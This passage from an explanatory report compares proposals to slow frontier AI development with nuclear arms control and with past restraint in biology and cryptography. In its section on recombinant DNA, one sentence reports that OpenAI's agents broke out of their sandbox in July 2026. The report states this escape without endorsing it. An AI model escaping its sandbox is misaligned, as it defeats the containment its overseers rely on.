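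| Amodei's levels | Start with narrow bans and go further if possible | Depends on the level | The early levels don't slow AI |

Publishing all research would make secret work easier to spot and give companies less reason to do it. China would also get many of the American methods it now has to copy or steal, which might persuade it to sign an agreement limiting the pace but lead the United States to refuse.

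The two full designs also differ in how they would end. The MIRI draft would last until developers could build superintelligence safely. Plan A would let AI advance under supervision, but the overhang could be dangerous if the agreement collapsed. To address this, AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", which would put both sides' chips at risk in a collapse. This could deter a government from leaving, but it would also make a false accusation of cheating extremely dangerous.

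Amodei's levels are easier to start because neither side gives up much by banning AI-assisted biological weapons. The higher levels would conflict with his wish to keep China behind. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States needs a credible threat to restrict trade. China's reaction to Amodei's essay supports the first part of that argument. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Threats might get China to negotiate, but they might also convince its leaders that they need their own frontier AI.

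### Lessons from nuclear treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear weapons without trusting each other. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* observes that major arms-control agreements used ceilings, timetables, verification and phased reductions rather than demanding that everyone stop at once. These methods are closer to pacing than to a ban. The two powers also began with limits they could check. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed underground tests, which were hard to detect from a distance.

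Amodei models his speed limit on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missile launchers, but nobody can count self-improvement. A limit on chips or large data centres would fit the comparison better. But SALT also shows how a limit on one quantity can fail. The 1972 agreement froze the number of launchers but not warheads, so both sides fitted more warheads to each missile. Better training methods could weaken a compute limit in much the same way.

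France and China stayed outside the test ban and went on testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The two superpowers still kept the treaty, because neither France nor China was close to overtaking them. An AI agreement between the United States and China might also survive outsiders, as long as nobody else had enough chips to catch up.

The incentives also differ from those in missile control. Missiles earn nothing, so a ceiling on them saved both governments money, while a better AI model can earn billions of dollars in peacetime. But a country that breaks an AI agreement could be the first one harmed by its own system. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, suggests building talks on that shared vulnerability and thinks calling China a "grave danger" makes those talks harder.

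### Where diplomacy stands

The White House Accord of September doesn't limit the pace of development. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign. The signatories will meet regularly to develop common standards, which could give them practice working together.

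The United States and China have made a smaller start. In November 2024 they agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. Before their talks in September 2026, the Center for American Progress urged them to discuss the loss of control over AI and ways to moderate its speed, but warned against expecting a treaty. Around Xi Jinping's state visit that month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could keep one country from mistaking the other's runaway AI for a deliberate attack, though it wouldn't slow AI development.

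Other efforts include more countries, but not always the ones that matter most for pace. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits, The Next Web reports. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera.

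Some specialists expect a serious agreement only after a disaster. In Shapira's interview *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI calls a treaty a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects Trump and Xi to negotiate directly after an AI incident that kills people. A deal without a formal treaty has a legal precedent in the 1972 missile agreement, which Congress approved by ordinary majority votes. But Harris warns that the technology to confirm that China had stopped does not yet exist. Governments could start developing it now, before agreeing on any limit, as both AI Futures Project and Fist and colleagues recommend.

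## Has a whole field of research been slowed on purpose before?

Scientists and governments have deliberately slowed parts of a field, sometimes for years, but they did not slow a whole field in any of four well-known cases. The restrictions covered particular experiments, one medical use, or exports, and most other work continued.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

By 1973, biologists could join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, usually *E. coli*, some strains of which live in the human gut. Some researchers feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread antibiotic resistance or cause cancer.

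In July 1974, eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. It asked scientists worldwide to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. It also asked them not to join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Other work on recombinant DNA could continue, though the letter urged caution in putting animal DNA into bacteria. The signatories acknowledged that the danger was potential rather than demonstrated.

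Nobody could legally enforce the moratorium, and many scientists protested. Even so, everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It probably helped that the letter asked for a short delay and proposed an international meeting early the next year to discuss the dangers.

About 150 scientists, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA research. A general moratorium had been in place for about seven months. The scientists agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment. The riskiest permitted work needed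 airlocks, filtered air and bacteria that could not grow outside the laboratory. Scientists were still to avoid some experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in 1976. Congress passed no law, but the NIH paid for most of the US research and could withhold funding. In Europe, the molecular biology organisation EMBO had its own advisory committee on recombinant DNA from 1975 to 1980, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. Within a few years, experience suggested that the dangers were small.

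The moratorium ended quickly partly because biologists found a way to make the work safer. One NIH safety level required bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The nearest equivalent for AI is a sandbox, but OpenAI's agents broke out of theirs in July 2026.

### Gain-of-function research, 2014–17

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new or stronger abilities, often to learn how a pandemic might begin. In 2011, scientists revealed that they had made a deadly bird flu spread easily among ferrets. Flu researchers agreed in early 2012 to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted more than a year, according to NPR's *NIH Lifts Ban On Research That Could Make Deadly Viruses Even Worse* (2017).

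In October 2014, after accidents involving anthrax and smallpox at American laboratories, the U.S. government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals (U.S. Government, 2014). It planned to adopt a new policy and end the pause within a year, but this took three years and two months.

The restriction was narrow. The NIH initially identified 18 projects that the restriction might affect, according to a Q&A from the U.S. Government (2014). Officials stopped work under contract but asked researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily. Computer modelling continued, as did most studies of natural viruses.

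The US government had some influence abroad through its funding. Ron Fouchier, a virologist in the Netherlands, received orders to stop his NIH-funded experiments. But the government could only encourage laboratories it did not fund to join the pause, and some scientists wondered whether the research would move overseas.

Officials also had trouble deciding which experiments to stop. NPR's *NIH Allows Restart of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014) describes scientists who were adapting the MERS virus to mice to test vaccines. They argued that the changes would probably make the virus worse only for mice, and the NIH let them resume after two months. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that the NIH's director later said the agency had kept funding some gain-of-function experiments throughout the moratorium.

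The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for the most dangerous proposals, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). Under the new rules, researchers had to show that no safer method could answer their question equally well. In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch pointed out that this left a loophole, because only the dangerous experiment can answer a question such as whether one particular strain can evolve to spread among ferrets.

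The pause was to end once a policy was adopted, so it could end without agreement about the risk. The dispute returned, and in 2025 the NIH suspended or terminated its funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research under an executive order. In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* prohibited federal funding for it. According to the policy, stopping such research at every American organisation would require a new statute.

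### Heritable genome editing

A child born from a gene-edited embryo may pass the changes on to later generations. Many countries forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* describes a survey of 39 countries, in which 25 had banned human genome editing by law and four, including China, had banned it by guidelines, which are harder to enforce. Since 2015, the US Congress has prevented the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials.

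The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke this restraint. In 2018 he announced the birth of twins he had edited as embryos to protect them from HIV. The organisers of an international summit said such trials were still too risky, but that it was time to define a responsible route towards them. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. Leading scientists called for a worldwide moratorium on heritable editing while supporting laboratory research, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*.

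The breach led to stricter rules rather than a race. One likely reason is that most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so editing would help few of them. But commercial interest is growing. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three startups that in 2025 were considering editing embryos for pregnancies. One has since closed, and its co-founder Cathy Tie has started another, Origin Genomics. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that Origin is testing its gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos and wants to convince the world that the benefits outweigh the risks.

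### Cryptography in the 1990s

American controls on encryption were much less successful. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, and the government feared that foreign states and criminals would use strong encryption to hide their messages. It classed encryption software as a weapon, so companies needed a licence to export it, although Americans could use encryption of any strength at home.

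From 1992, companies could export some encryption products fairly easily if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 128-bit key, which companies could use in products sold at home, has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many.

This limit was clear but soon went out of date. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in eight days using ordinary computers at his institute and a few others. Strong encryption was also easy to copy. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free program called PGP in 1991, and it quickly spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years but brought no charges. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

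American software companies complained that they were losing business, and online shops needed encryption that customers could trust. In January 2000 the government let companies export strong encryption to most customers after a technical review. The controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products, but cryptographers had continued their research. Because of the controls, many websites and browsers still supported the weak encryption once meant for export, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick them into using it.

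### Is restraint more common than people think?

Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people commonly slow valuable technologies because of worries about safety or ethics. She is replying to people who call a slowdown of AI unrealistic, who often assume that it would be unprecedented. Her examples include nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and vaccines against strep A bacteria. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Embryo editing is especially useful to her argument because many countries have avoided it without an agreement to do so.

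Grace also thinks economic pressure is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. This shows that a valuable technology can go undeveloped for years. But researchers neglected penicillin and found it hard to purify, so the delay is weak evidence about whether people can hold back a technology on purpose.

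Her list doesn't show how often restraint succeeds, because it leaves out failed attempts such as the export controls on encryption. Some of the technologies might have stalled without any restraint, since nuclear power stations are expensive to build and few people would pay for a cloned child. But people easily forget successful restraint, because they rarely think about a vaccine that nobody developed.

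These errors can be large. Suppose 50 technologies fail to appear after someone tries to stop them, and 40 would have failed anyway. Restraint stopped the other 10. Crediting it with all 50 overstates its effect fivefold, and crediting it with only the five that someone remembers understates its effect by half.

One way to tell whether a restriction held back work that people wanted to do is to see whether they take it up once the restriction ends. The restrictions on recombinant DNA and on virology experiments both did, since recombinant DNA became the basis of a large industry and several virologists planned to resume their experiments in 2017. Embryo editing is harder to judge because it is still risky and most couples have an alternative. Grace is therefore right that restraint is not unusual, but her examples are better evidence for narrow restrictions than for a long slowdown of a very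 profitable technology.

### How does frontier AI compare?

Restraint should be easier when few people can do the work, outsiders can see it and there is little money in it. A clear rule and a condition for resuming should also help. In the table, "yes" means that a feature favours restraint:

| Feature | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function | Embryo editing | Cryptography | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
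| Few actors | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes, for now |
| Visible work | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Little commercial reward | Yes | Yes | Yes, until recently | No | No |
| Clear line | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Condition for resuming | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Proposed only |

Only a handful of companies can now train a frontier model, whereas any good programmer could write encryption software. But the best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, which means many more people soon gain access to similar abilities.

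Officials can easily spot the large data centres where companies train AI, but not the ideas that make training more efficient. They faced a similar problem with embryo editing. They can inspect a fertility clinic, but He Jiankui worked in secret, and the world learned of his experiment only after the gene-edited twins were born.

The biggest difference between AI and the biological cases is commercial reward. Asilomar's participants noted that recombinant DNA had no practical use yet, and the first large company built on it, Genentech, was founded only in 1976. AI already earns its developers billions of dollars. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may be able to. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. The training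 delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show that AI companies can sometimes hold back, though so far only briefly.

Even a clear limit may not last. Like the 40-bit limit, a cap on training compute would be a number that officials can check but that technical progress makes obsolete. The scientists at Asilomar expected this problem and asked for continual reassessment of their rules.

There is also no agreed condition for resuming frontier AI development after a slowdown. Amodei and OpenAI propose safety thresholds, but nobody has settled what those should be. The gain-of-function pause suggests that the thresholds should depend on evidence about the danger. A slowdown that ended once a new policy was adopted could leave the danger unchanged.

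Governments also have less financial influence over AI companies than the NIH had over biologists. The companies mostly pay for their own research, so officials can't slow it by withholding grants. Controlling the supply of advanced chips is the closest substitute, but a lasting limit would probably need a law, as the US government now acknowledges for privately funded gain-of-function research.

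Four cases are too few to show which feature matters most. The cryptography controls faced both many actors and strong commercial demand, so it is unclear which did more to defeat them. Demand for frontier AI is also strong, but for now only a few companies can build it. If commercial demand was the main reason the cryptography controls failed, a pace limit on AI would probably meet the same resistance. If the number of actors mattered more, a limit has its best chance while that number is small.
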